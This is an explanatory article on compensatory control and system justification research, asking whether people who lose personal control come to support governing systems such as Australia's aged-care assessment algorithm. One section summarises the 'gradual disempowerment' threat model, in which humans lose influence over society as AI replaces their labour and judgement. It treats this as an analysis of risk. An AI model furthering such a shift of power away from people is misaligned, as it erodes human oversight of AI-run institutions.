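# Compensatory control and system justification: whether people who lose personal control come to support the systems that govern them, including AI-run ones

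## Personal control, outside systems and the question AI raises

Compensatory control and system justification are two ideas from social psychology about why people support the institutions that govern them. Compensatory control means making up for having little control over one's own life by believing more strongly in other sources of order, such as a government or a god. System justification means seeing the existing social, economic or political order as fair and legitimate, and defending it. Psychologists developed both ideas with human institutions in mind. The ideas now bear on AI because governments let software make some decisions that officials used to make, and because some AI researchers expect people to have less influence over their own societies as software takes over more of these decisions.

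Home care for older people in Australia is one such case. An assessor records an applicant's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a national digital system, and an algorithm turns them into a funding level. The tool can affect both the services a person gets and the share of the cost they pay, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Since November 2025, assessors have been unable to override the algorithm's result even when they disagree with it, as Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*.

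One claimant has a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength, and needs physiotherapy to keep walking. The claimant's partner started a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. It says the old system had put the claimant on the third of four levels of support. At reassessment, the algorithm chose the third of eight levels, which the partner calls "a fraction of the support". The couple cannot pay the difference from a pension of $900 a fortnight, so the physiotherapy has to stop.

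This household fought the system rather than coming to defend it. However, the case cannot show what most claimants do, because people who have accepted an algorithm do not start petitions about it.

The Australian tool is also much simpler than the language models that most people now mean by AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as a "rules-based algorithm". The example is useful because software makes a consequential decision that nobody at the assessment may change. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in October 2026 that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" but did not test whether its results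 were clinically correct. The minister responsible, Sam Rae, defended the tool in parliament by saying that the algorithm relies on what assessors document first, as Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*. The department presents standardization as a way to share out limited money consistently.

An AI-run system is an institution in which AI makes consequential decisions about people, rather than a tool that a person directs. Much of what governments are buying is still a tool. In the United States, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and a New Hampshire project that uses Google's Gemini to streamline unemployment claims. Florida's 2027 budget comes closer to an AI-run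 system by including AI that checks who is eligible for food assistance.

### Perceived control and actual power

Perceived personal control is a person's belief that their own actions shape what happens to them. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* uses a similar definition and treats two older concepts, locus of control and self-efficacy, as much the same thing. Locus of control is whether people think that situations are within their control or outside it, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can exercise control over one's surroundings. Researchers mostly measure perceived control by asking people about it. The Personal Mastery Scale, which *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67* used with older people, has seven statements for people to agree or disagree with, such as "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Experimenters try to lower the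 belief with a control threat, which may be as mild as asking someone to recall an incident they could not influence.

People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have, even in a laboratory. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave 130 young adults electric shocks together with bursts of noise, and told all of them that pressing the correct key would stop both. This was true for 50 of them, but for the other 80 the keys did nothing, and the researchers matched the length of each trial to average times from the first group. Participants rated their control five times during the experiment, and a statistical model grouped them by whether their ratings stayed low, stayed at a medium level, or rose.

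Of the 80 people whose keys did nothing, 38 (47.5%) were in the medium or rising class. Of the 50 who did have control, eight were in the low one. People in the low class also felt more helpless, even after adjusting for whether their keys worked, though their slightly longer average shocks may explain part of the difference. The average rating of control was 3.4 on a seven-point scale where the keys worked and between 2.2 and 2.7 where they did not, so belief followed reality, but loosely. The same could happen in a benefits office. A claimant who has never heard of her right to a review has more power than she feels, while another, chatting with a patient and helpful chatbot, may feel in control of an application whose outcome she cannot affect.

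### Endorsing, putting up with and resisting a system

An external system is an agent or institution outside the person that people see as imposing order. Governments, gods and workplace hierarchies are the usual examples, and an AI system might be another. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* (2015), a review of the research, describes people who restore their sense of control by affiliating with systems "perceived to be acting on the self's behalf". On that description, a powerful and orderly algorithm qualifies only if the person thinks it is in some sense on her side.

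A claimant who has lost part of her care may endorse the system, meaning she believes it is legitimate or desirable, perhaps because one set of rules for everybody seems fair to her even though her own result was poor. She may acquiesce, which means not resisting, whatever she thinks of the system. For example, she might cancel her physiotherapy and not ask for a review because she is tired or does not know how to request one. Or she may resist by demanding a review or joining a lawsuit.

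Behaviour is a poor guide to belief here. A claimant who approves of the algorithm and one who despises it but has given up behave alike. Resistance is also ambiguous. Liao reports that requests for review of the Australian tool's decisions have risen nearly sixfold, but a person can contest her own classification without objecting to the tool. The campaign to put humans back in charge is a clearer case of resistance to the system itself, and it has had some success. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed a bill for a human override against the votes of the governing Labor party, and that Rae then promised a form of human oversight of the government's own design.

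Elsewhere the dispute has gone to court. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes how a South African think tank and #PayTheGrants, a civil society movement, challenged the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant. The High Court found the vetting unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed. In Arkansas, the lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued over an algorithm that had cut home-care hours for thousands of people. De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. Because organizations or a lawyer led these challenges, it is unclear what the other people affected thought or whether they would have acted on their own.

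### The gradual disempowerment argument

These disputes concern one public service at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over whole societies in a similar piecemeal way. They start from the view that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because the systems cannot run without human labour and judgement. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people.

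AI could remove the implicit kind of influence and also weaken the explicit kind. Once machines do most work better or more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Wages stop being people's main source of income. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, much as oil states depend on oil, and have less reason to listen to citizens whose earnings they no longer need. Machines replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. This requires only that firms, officials and consumers follow their immediate incentives, not that any AI system plot or seize power.

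Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would rescue another. For instance, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, those people rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. In relative disempowerment, they stay prosperous, public services run well and elections continue, but they lose influence over important decisions. The milder version is psychologically more puzzling, because people might barely notice that they were losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that formal authority could outlast effective influence.

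This forecast is conditional, and parts of it are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Handing over a decision also doesn't always mean losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change objectives and rules. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use language models, holds that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem. The Australian assessors, by contrast, complain that they cannot take the decision back.

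Public consent matters to the argument because states depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even collecting taxes and keeping order require widespread voluntary compliance, and that autocracies too need "a degree of popular support or acquiescence". Since acquiescence is enough, AI-run institutions can spread without being admired, as long as the public does not obstruct them. Consent also matters for the remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest, which include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms that favour human agency. Voters would have to want these measures enough to accept their drawbacks. Consent probably matters most early on, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or labour, and can predict and shut down unrest before it spreads, has much less to fear from their disapproval.

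Kulveit and colleagues attribute the likely failure to resist disempowerment mainly to competition and to pressures that spread from one system to another. The feelings of the people losing influence play a small part in their account, and psychological research might fill this gap. If people who lose control come to rely more on whatever is in charge, each transfer of authority would reduce opposition to the next. If they fight back, their resistance would slow the process, at least while protest still works.

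### Four premises

The inference from lost control to support for AI-run systems needs four premises:

1. Wider use of AI lowers people's perceived control.
2. Lower perceived control raises support for external systems.
3. AI-run systems count as external systems in people's eyes.
4. The added support outweighs the resistance that lost control also provokes.

Any of them could fail while the others held. Kulveit and colleagues write about actual power, and people can lose power without feeling less in control, as the Mainz participants with dead keys demonstrated. Somebody with a capable AI assistant may well feel more in control while deciding less. The link from low control to support for outside systems has the most direct experimental backing. *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported three experiments in which lowering people's sense of control caused them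 to defend such systems more strongly, but the systems were governmental and religious.

Extending the argument from governments and gods to AI raises a further difficulty, because a person who has lost control to an algorithm can turn to other systems, including some that compete with it. The Australian petition asks a minister to put qualified health professionals in charge, which is an appeal to two established authorities against a new one. Lost control could therefore raise support for the government and lower support for the AI that the government uses. A study that measures only support cannot show whether support outweighs resistance, however large the effect it finds.

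Most of the evidence on these premises comes from surveys and experiments, which tend to report results in different units. A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1 (they rise in step). A standardized difference (d) is the gap between two groups' averages relative to the spread of individuals within the groups, so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

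Psychologists disagree about how people respond to losing control. Compensatory control theory predicts that they will replace it with order from outside. System justification theory emphasizes dependence and predicts that people who rely on a system will find reasons to think it fair. Research on reactance and group-based control challenges both theories. Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody has threatened or removed. In group-based control, people regain a sense of control by identifying with a group that can act. The partner who started the petition fits group-based control most easily, while the claimants who never asked for a review are harder to match to a theory.

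## The view that people replace lost control with outside order

Aaron Kay, Danielle Gaucher, Kristin Laurin, Adam Galinsky and the other psychologists who developed compensatory control theory think that people want control because it serves a more basic need to believe that events are not random. Someone who feels in charge of her own life has good reason to believe this, and so does someone who feels in charge of very little but trusts that God or a competent government is in control. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020), in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, describe the two sorts of control as "functionally equivalent and therefore substitutable".

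In *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, a doctoral thesis that Kay co-supervised, Friesen (2013) compares the sense of order to a glass that people like to keep full. They can fill it with personal control, outside control or a mixture, and if one source runs low, they top it up from another. So people who lose faith in the government should come to feel more in control themselves, or become more religious.

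### The mechanism, step by step

Suppose a foreign owner closes a factory, and a machinist who has worked there diligently for twenty years loses her job. This is a control threat because nothing she did could have saved the job. It also suggests that effort may have little to do with reward. According to the theory, that thought troubles her apart from the lost wages, so she becomes anxious and looks for signs of order. She might pray more, think better of the government's plans for the region, or decide that a secret deal explains the closure. Any of these would make the world look less random and ease her anxiety.

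In *Who needs control?*, Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe a last stage, after relief, in which people recover their sense of personal control and get on with their goals. Planning makes sense only in a fairly predictable world, so a machinist who trusts the government's plan may apply for jobs with more confidence. In one experiment they cite, members of ethnic minorities in Canada read that their society was becoming fairer. They were then more motivated to pursue their long-term goals than people who had read something unrelated. Relying on an outside system is therefore different from giving up, although it could still make people less inclined to change that system.

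Good luck can also threaten a person's sense of control. Someone who wins a lottery has learned that major events in her life can happen by chance. This is useful to researchers because they can lower people's sense of control without making them miserable.

### God and the government

Kay and colleagues used this method in the first of the five studies in *God and the government*. They asked some participants to recall a positive event from the past few months that they had controlled, and others to recall one over which they had absolutely no control. When Friesen later gave people the same task, they wrote about lottery windfalls, unexpected bonuses and surprise concert tickets. Friesen notes that the task changes how much control people feel they have, but not their mood or self-esteem.

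Participants who had recalled an event they could not control then reported stronger belief in God, but only when the questions described God as controlling events, not when they described God as a creator. This matters because a general wish for comfort should have raised belief in both cases. However, *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019), which Kay co-wrote, notes that the experiment had only nine people per group and reports an attempt with 829 people that did not reproduce the result.

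In the second study, Kay and colleagues examined why belief in a controlling God might rise. After recalling an event beyond their control, people were more likely to deny that accidental happenings controlled their lives or that things were mostly a matter of chance. This is surprising, because they had just been thinking about an example of chance. The researchers interpret the denial as a defence against an unwelcome thought, and it statistically explained the stronger belief. This result fits the theory but does not prove that the denial came first, because people who have just affirmed that God controls the world could hardly then call it random.

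Kay and colleagues' third study looked at government instead of God, using survey data from 67 nations instead of experiments. People who felt less control over their lives were more likely to want the government to take more responsibility. According to Patheos' *Out of control* (2009), the blogger Tom Rees's account of the research, this pattern disappeared in countries with corrupt governments. The theory can explain the exception, since people can't rely on a corrupt government to maintain order.

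Self-interest could also explain why people with little control over their lives want more from the state. They are often poor, and poor people have material reasons to want government help, unless officials are likely to steal the money. Wanting a government to do more is also different from thinking it legitimate. An unemployed man may want the state to provide jobs because he is disgusted with how little it does now.

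The fourth study came closer to measuring legitimacy. Participants made to feel less in control defended their country's social and political system more strongly and were more resistant to changing it. According to Patheos, only those who already trusted the government reacted this way, so the finding is no evidence that losing control can win over a system's opponents.

In the fifth study, Kay and colleagues tested the effect in reverse. Participants tried to make a green circle appear on a screen by pressing a key, but none of them had any influence over it. Those who had first watched a video about the government's incompetence at keeping order were more likely to think that they were controlling the circle. If thinking about disorder simply made people gloomy and passive, they should have felt less control. A false sense of control is harder to explain in other ways than passivity would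 have been.

### The part that anxiety plays

The theory depends on people feeling uneasy about randomness, because otherwise they would have no reason to look for order. Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, tested this step by asking 47 participants to imagine being alone at night with somebody pursuing them. In one version of the story they saved themselves by phoning the police, and in the other the police arrived by chance. Among people who imagined the chance rescue, those who felt more anxious afterwards believed more strongly in a controlling God. Anxiety and belief were unrelated among those who imagined phoning for help.

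Rees noticed that the non-anxious people in the lucky-rescue group had strikingly low belief in God, and he wondered whether people who stay calm during a scary story are simply less religious to begin with. This is a fair worry, because the researchers assigned the endings but could not assign the anxiety. It doesn't by itself explain why the link between anxiety and belief appeared after only one of the two endings. But with about two dozen people hearing each ending, a few unusually calm atheists in one group could have produced the difference.

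Kay, David Moscovitch and Laurin tested whether people turn to God to calm the unease that randomness causes. In their experiment, described by Bownds (2010), every participant swallowed a pill presented as a herbal supplement. The researchers told half of them that it sometimes caused arousal as a side effect, and then exposed some participants to reminders of randomness. People who could blame their unease on the pill shouldn't need to turn to God, so the researchers expected the reminders to strengthen belief only among those who thought the pill had no side effects. The reminders did seem to strengthen belief in that group, but Hoogeveen and colleagues reanalysed the data and rate the evidence from this and several similar studies as only "anecdotal to moderate".

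People also differ in how much a loss of control bothers them. Noordewier and Rutjens asked 161 people at Leiden University to write about an event that they could not control. Those with a strong need for structure, who agreed with statements such as "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life", rated the event as more important and more unpleasant. Two independent readers found no sign in the stories that these people had picked worse events. So the same loss of control might lead one person to look for order but have little effect on another.

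### One outside system in place of another

If the glass comparison is right, God and government should be able to replace each other even when people's personal control hasn't changed. Kay, Shepherd and colleagues (2010), in *For God (or) country*, call this a hydraulic relation, like two connected pistons where pushing one down raises the other.

Kay and colleagues first looked for this pattern around Malaysia's 2008 general election. They questioned university students two weeks before the vote and again two weeks after it, according to Scientific American's *In God We Trust*. After the vote, the students perceived less instability, had more confidence in the government, were more inclined to defend its legitimacy and believed less strongly in a controlling God. Kay and colleagues acknowledged that something else may have changed during those four weeks.

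Experiments can deal with that problem. In the second study, 48 Canadians read one of two invented news articles, according to Pacific Standard's *The Psychological Seesaw of God and Country*. One article suggested that the national government might soon fall, and the other suggested that it was secure. Readers of the first article were more willing to believe that events unfold according to a plan made by God or some other nonhuman being.

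Canadians who read that their government is collapsing may turn to religion because their national identity feels less meaningful, and not only because they have lost a source of order. The third study tested this possibility. An article about instability strengthened belief in a God who controls events but had no effect on belief in God as a source of meaning. The fourth study tested the reverse, whether weakening belief in a controlling God increases support for the political system. Participants read a fake article from the journal *Science*. One version argued that even if God existed, God could not possibly exert any control over the universe. People who read this version rated their country's political system more favourably than people who read a version arguing the opposite.

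Data from outside the laboratory also support this view, though less clearly. The Acton Institute (2018), an American think tank that favours free markets, discusses a study that compared government spending on health care and education with religious observance across countries and US states. Places with more spending were less religious. Between 2008 and 2013, better government services in one year also predicted lower religiosity one or two years later. The researchers concluded that people can look to the government for the power and order they find in God. But churches also run schools, hospitals and food banks, so some people may stop attending because they no longer need those services, which has nothing to do with a fear of randomness.

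The Malaysian and Canadian results complicate the idea that insecurity makes people defend whoever is in charge. The students responded to doubts about their government by moving some of their faith elsewhere, not by defending the government.

### Four ways to restore a sense of control

People might also find order in sources other than God and government. Mark Landau, Kay and Jennifer Whitson sort the possible responses to lost control into four strategies in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*. The Australian home-care claimant whose support an algorithm has cut could try any of them.

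- **Personal agency.** She can strengthen her belief in her own powers, for instance by reminding herself that she has won arguments with officials before.
- **External systems.** She can rely on something powerful that she thinks will act for her, such as her doctor, the Ombudsman or God.
- **Specific structure.** She can look for clear links between actions and results in the situation that is troubling her. She might work out which answers in the assessment lead to a higher level of support.
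- **Nonspecific structure.** She can seek simple, clear and consistent interpretations of things that have nothing to do with her care.

Landau, Kay and Whitson added the last strategy to the existing list. In experiments that Friesen reviews, people who lacked control saw pictures in random visual static and preferred products with well-defined boundaries. In another experiment, participants read two descriptions of a degenerative disease. In one, the disease moved through five fixed stages. In the other, it followed no set order but had a more hopeful outlook. Of the people whose sense of control the researchers had threatened, 46% preferred the orderly disease despite its worse outlook, compared with 18% of the others.

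Support for a government or an algorithm belongs mainly to the second strategy. A person who has lost control can also respond in three other ways, two of which require no outside authority. Evidence that control threats make people see patterns in static is therefore of little help in judging whether such threats make people support institutions, even though the theory explains both in the same way. The review's meta-analysis of 55 studies concerns nonspecific structure.

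### Meritocracy and hierarchy

Ideas about how society works can be a source of order, as gods and governments can. Goode, Keefer and Molina (2014), in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, studied the belief that hard work guarantees success. This belief can supply order both by giving people a way to get ahead and by assuring them that the economy will reward their effort.

In the first study, 64 Americans wrote about an incident in which they had either complete control or none. Those who described having none agreed more with meritocratic statements, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the others, a standardized difference of about 0.6. Either remembering a loss of control had raised the belief or remembering control had lowered it, so a second study, with 89 people, added a group who just described their day. That group averaged 3.81, close to the 3.92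 of the people who recalled having control, while those who recalled having none averaged 4.54. Remembering a loss of control therefore appears to have raised belief in meritocracy.

The second study also measured the later steps of the mechanism. People who recalled having no control were more anxious about the future, at 4.2 compared with 3.5 in the neutral group. A few minutes later, after answering the questions on meritocracy, they were about as optimistic about their finances as everybody else. A gap in optimism appeared only when Goode and colleagues adjusted for belief in meritocracy. They infer that the belief had restored people's optimism. People who felt optimistic about money may also have found it easier to believe in meritocracy.

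To test the direction of the effect, Goode and colleagues had 84 people recall a loss of control and then read an essay about either meritocracy or economics in general. Those who read about meritocracy were more optimistic about their finances (5.27 versus 4.5). But the study had no comparison group that hadn't recalled a loss of control. An essay saying that talented and hardworking people get ahead might cheer up anybody, so the result cannot show that the essay met a special need in people who felt powerless.

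Friesen's thesis deals with hierarchy, and Friesen, Kay and colleagues (2014) later published the research. In a first study of 73 Americans, people associated hierarchy with structure, predictability and stability. They associated equality with fairness but also with chaos, and thought equality was closer to how people should organize themselves. If the theory is right, losing control should make people care more about the structure hierarchy offers and put up with its unfairness.

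Several experiments suggest that people favor hierarchy more when their sense of control is threatened. In one, 168 people each read an article that described the economy as volatile, the world as random, or American farmers as doing fine. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "Every company needs a boss who is in charge of everybody else". On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 5.05 after the economy article, 4.84 after the randomness article and 4.66 after the farming article. Among participants with jobs, the effect did not depend on their rank at work, which would be surprising if people liked hierarchies only because they pictured themselves at the top. Across the experiments on preferences for hierarchy, the average standardized difference was 0.41.

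The most informative experiment made hierarchy look disorderly. Friesen asked 141 people to recall an event that they had or had not controlled. About half then read that employees in hierarchical companies often compete for power and don't know what their duties are, although the resulting flexibility can help a company adapt. Among these readers, the effect of lost control was reversed, and those who had recalled an uncontrolled event liked hierarchy less than those who had recalled a controlled one. People who lose control therefore seem to be drawn to hierarchy for its order, rather than for having superiors.

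The experiment is weaker than it looks, though. Among people who had not read about the jostling, losing control increased liking for hierarchy, but by too little to rule out chance. Friesen also excluded 14 participants, mainly for signs of carelessness. When they were included, the main results were no longer reliably statistically significant.

In a final experiment, 69 people rated how appealing they found 20 jobs. Those who had recalled a loss of control were more attracted to jobs that maintain differences between social groups, even low-status ones. However, one of these jobs was in a human resources department that emphasized merit policies, while its counterpart emphasized employment equity. Given what Goode and colleagues found, the participants may have been drawn to merit rather than to hierarchy.

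### What people need from a substitute

The experiments suggest that an outside system can make up for lost control only if it seems powerful enough to affect events. People who recalled losing control believed more strongly in a God who controls the world, but not in one who merely created it. People who read an article casting doubt on God's power to intervene viewed their political system more favorably.

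A substitute for personal control must also seem orderly to the person who needs it. Australia's home-care algorithm applies fixed rules, but a claimant who cannot see why the result went against her may find it arbitrary. The disorderly company in Friesen's experiment had powerful bosses, but it did not appeal to people who had lost control.

The last condition is that the system must seem to be on people's side. In the 2008 experiment, whether people defended the political system depended on their trust in the government, and Friesen found a similar pattern for corruption in survey data on about 43,000 people in 57 countries. People who felt less in control supported hierarchical forms of government more, such as rule by a strong leader, even after Friesen adjusted for income, social class and political orientation. There was no such link in countries with corrupt governments. Corruption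 is an imperfect test of this condition, because a corrupt official is unpredictable as well as self-serving.

Some findings appear to contradict this view outright. Gibbs and colleagues cite research in which people who felt little personal control were more likely to believe in conspiracies by powerful groups other than their own, including antisemitic conspiracy theories. They conclude that the agents people look to for order "do not have to be benevolent". Believing in a hostile power can satisfy the need for order by making events explicable, but supporting that power seems to require also believing that it means well. If people already distrust a powerful system, losing control might therefore convince them that it is behind everything that happens and make them hate it more.

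With so many possible substitutes, almost any reaction to lost control could count as compensation after the fact. The theory therefore needs a way to predict which substitute people will choose. Goode and colleagues credit Kay and Richard Eibach with suggesting that people choose beliefs that are common in their culture and have served them well before, and beliefs that match the area of life where they lost control. A man whose girlfriend has left him, for example, may find more comfort in the idea of soul mates than in a strong national government. Goode and colleagues doubt that their own results would hold outside the United States, because fewer people elsewhere grow up with the American dream.

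Culture may even affect whether losing control is a threat. Gibbs and colleagues note that the vast majority of this research comes from Western societies. They argue that where people see themselves more as members of a group and expect to adjust to others, having little personal control need not make the world seem disorderly. For example, an office worker who has always fitted in with her colleagues' plans may find her day predictable even though she decided none of it.

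None of these conditions requires the substitute to be the existing system. Established institutions have an advantage because they are familiar and visibly in charge, but they lose it when they look weak, chaotic or corrupt. Kay and Eibach (2013), in *Compensatory Control and Its Implications for Ideological Extremism*, apply the same model to extreme ideologies, whose followers often want to overthrow the existing order. Support for strong leaders in Friesen's survey data is also ambiguous, because in a democracy it may be support for a different system.

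Friesen advises people who want to flatten hierarchies to show how disorderly the present arrangement is and how orderly the alternative would be, because an audience that feels powerless will be reluctant to give up one source of structure without another. The thesis also identifies a case in which the need for order would conflict with the wish to defend the existing system. In a workers' cooperative that has run on equal terms for years, equality is the status quo. If its members lost their sense of control, compensatory control theory predicts that they would start wanting a boss, whereas system justification theory predicts that they would defend the cooperative as it is.

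## The view that dependence makes people justify the system

According to system justification theory, people defend whatever arrangement they rely on, so workers in a steep hierarchy would defend it just as the cooperative's members would defend their equality. John Jost, who proposed the theory with Mahzarin Banaji in 1994, traces its central question to Etienne de la Boétie, a sixteenth-century French law student who wondered why whole nations obey a tyrant who has no power except what they give him. In *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, a summary of his 2020 book, Jost (2021) writes that people want to defend the systems "on which they depend for their existence and livelihood".

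### Self, group and system

The theory began as an account of stereotypes. In *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness*, Jost and Banaji (1994) proposed that people might use stereotypes to justify themselves, their group or the social system. A landlord who believes that poor people are lazy can feel that he deserves his wealth, which is ego-justification. A civilian may think of the enemy as savages to excuse what her country's army does, which is group-justification. In system-justification, people come to see existing arrangements as legitimate "even at the expense of personal and group interest". A poor cleaner who believes that poor people are lazy is an example, because the belief flatters neither her nor her group.

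Jost and Banaji also wanted to explain why groups with different interests agree about one another. They cite 1982 research in which Hispanic and black Americans held about the same stereotypes of each other as white Americans held of them. If stereotypes served only to defend one's own group, the three groups should have disagreed more. But people who watch the same television could also form the same stereotypes without wanting to defend anything. In 1994 Jost and Banaji themselves attributed such beliefs to how people process information in an ideological environment rather than to individual motives.

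*A quarter century of system justification theory* (Jost, 2019) reviews the evidence for the later claim that people want to see the system as fair. In one experiment, people read a speech criticizing either the American economic and political system or the way geologists do research. Those who read the political speech were then quicker to recognize words related to legitimacy, but this effect disappeared once they had a chance to affirm that the American system was good. This suggests that they wanted to see the system as legitimate and that affirming it satisfied the wish, since a habit of thought shouldn't disappear after people express it.

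Researchers usually measure system justification by asking how strongly people agree with statements such as "Society is set up so that people usually get what they deserve". Their answers show whether they endorse the system, not whether they obey it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?*, Kay explains that people who justify the status quo "come to see it as what should be".

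### Three needs

Suppose a nurse begins to suspect that her hospital's pay scale is unjust. If she challenges it, she can't be sure what would replace it, and she might lose her job or fall out with colleagues who think she is making trouble. If she decides the scale is fair, she avoids these problems. Jost describes three kinds of needs behind such a decision: epistemic (reducing uncertainty), existential (reducing threat and insecurity) and relational (getting along with other people and seeing the world as they do).

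Jost cites experiments on each need. People favour conservative or system-justifying positions more when they are distracted, short of time or drunk, and when something reminds them of death. Being excluded by others has the same effect in some experiments. In a survey in Argentina, people who disliked ambiguity, feared death and wanted to share other people's view of reality were more inclined to justify the economic system.

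Much of this evidence concerns conservatism, which is not quite the same as defending the existing order. In a survey of nearly 25,000 people in France, those who thought French society fair tended to be on the left. Jost suggests that the ideals of the French Revolution have become the established order there. This is plausible, but it means that a study showing only that fear makes people more conservative does not show that it makes them defend the system.

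Jost does not think that people always justify the system. Poor people's interests and loyalty to one another make them less inclined to do so, and Jost rejects the idea that they usually support the system more than rich people do. In *On Social Stability and Social Change*, Kay and Justin Friesen write that people justify the system more when it is threatened, when they depend on it, when they cannot escape it, and when they have little personal control.

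### How the theory differs from compensatory control

According to compensatory control theory, people who lose control want order and may find it in any source. System justification theory differs in that people defend the particular arrangement they depend on, so another source of order would not be a substitute.

The theories often predict the same behaviour. If a pensioner falls seriously ill and has to rely on a well-run public hospital, compensatory control theory predicts that she will trust the hospital more, because illness has made her life unpredictable and the hospital is orderly and on her side. System justification theory also predicts more trust, because depending on a bad hospital would be frightening. A researcher who measured only her trust could not tell which explanation was right.

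The two theories make different predictions when the system itself seems to be failing. The Canadians who read that their government might soon fall turned towards God, as compensatory control theory predicts. System justification theory instead predicts that people will defend a system under threat. Jost lists 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, in which criticism of a system or a threat to it led people to defend it in some way. For instance, Germans who had just thought about the Madrid terrorist attacks rated their own political system as more legitimate, and Americans who had read that their society was deteriorating preferred American products more strongly.

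This long list is weaker evidence than it seems. It consists of published successes, so readers cannot tell how many attempts failed. In one of the experiments, Britons who read about their country's decline became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, which compensatory control theory would explain just as easily. Also, a terrorist attack leaves the government in place, while news that the government is about to collapse means people can no longer rely on it. Perhaps people defend a system that is under attack but look for something else to rely on once they think it is finished.

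The theories also differ on what a system must be like to win support. The experiments on compensatory control suggest that it has to seem powerful, orderly and benevolent. If dependence is enough, it needs to seem none of these. Under compensatory control theory, a claimant who finds a benefits algorithm arbitrary should get no comfort from it, but if dependence is enough, she might still persuade herself that it is fair because she has no other income. This difference matters for the gradual disempowerment argument, in which many people could come to depend on the state.

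### Powerlessness, supervisors and governments

*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies of whether people who feel dependent see authority as more legitimate. It defines power as unequal control over valued resources, so people who lack power have to rely on others.

The first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of American employees. The more they depended on their job financially, the more legitimate they thought their supervisor was. According to Krakovsky (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, the most dependent workers were also the most likely to agree with statements such as "I am fairly paid at work". In the second study, people who generally felt powerless saw the economic system as more legitimate.

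Neither survey can show that dependence came first. A worker with a decent boss may stop looking for other jobs and so come to depend on the one she has. Workers who despise their boss and have savings may already have left. Dependent workers also have more reason to be careful about what they say about their employer, even to a stranger.

The third and fourth studies were experiments. Krakovsky describes one in which some participants wrote about a time when they had felt powerless, while the researchers put others in a powerful frame of mind. Everyone then saw statistics on inequality, such as that working women in the United States earned 17% less than men. They also read two explanations, one blaming the system and the other emphasizing the role of the people who lost out. Participants who had recalled being powerless were more likely to choose an explanation that made the inequality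 look legitimate, such as that women choose to leave the workforce.

However, people can accept an explanation for an inequality without approving of the inequality. Someone might think that women earn less because they leave work to look after children, and also think that this is a disgrace. The comparison Krakovsky describes could also mean that remembering power made people more critical, while remembering powerlessness had no effect. In the fifth study, which addressed this problem by including baseline conditions, an experience of powerlessness increased the perceived legitimacy of government authorities. The published summaries of the five studies give the direction of the effects but not their size or the number of participants.

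These experiments may also fit compensatory control theory better than the dependence view. Remembering being powerless in front of a strict teacher does not make a woman more dependent on the labour market, so if she then excuses the gender pay gap, greater dependence can hardly be the reason. A general need to see the world as orderly would explain her response more easily.

Earlier research by van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and Jost avoids this difficulty because it varied how much people depended on the authority they were judging. In two experiments, which van der Toorn describes in *The legitimation of inequality*, people who depended more on an authority saw it as more legitimate and deferred more to its additional requests. They also rated their own results more favourably, although everyone got the same results. Two field studies and a panel study found similar links between dependence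 and trust in schools, politics and the law.

Robb Willer, one of the researchers on the 2015 paper, explains the effect as a way of reducing dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. People find it unpleasant to think that they are unfairly disadvantaged. For those who can't change their circumstances, Willer told Krakovsky, "rationalizing them may feel like the only thing to do". But Willer also thinks that people deciding whether to challenge a superior first consider how it might hurt them. Many who stay quiet may therefore be acting out of caution, without having changed their minds.

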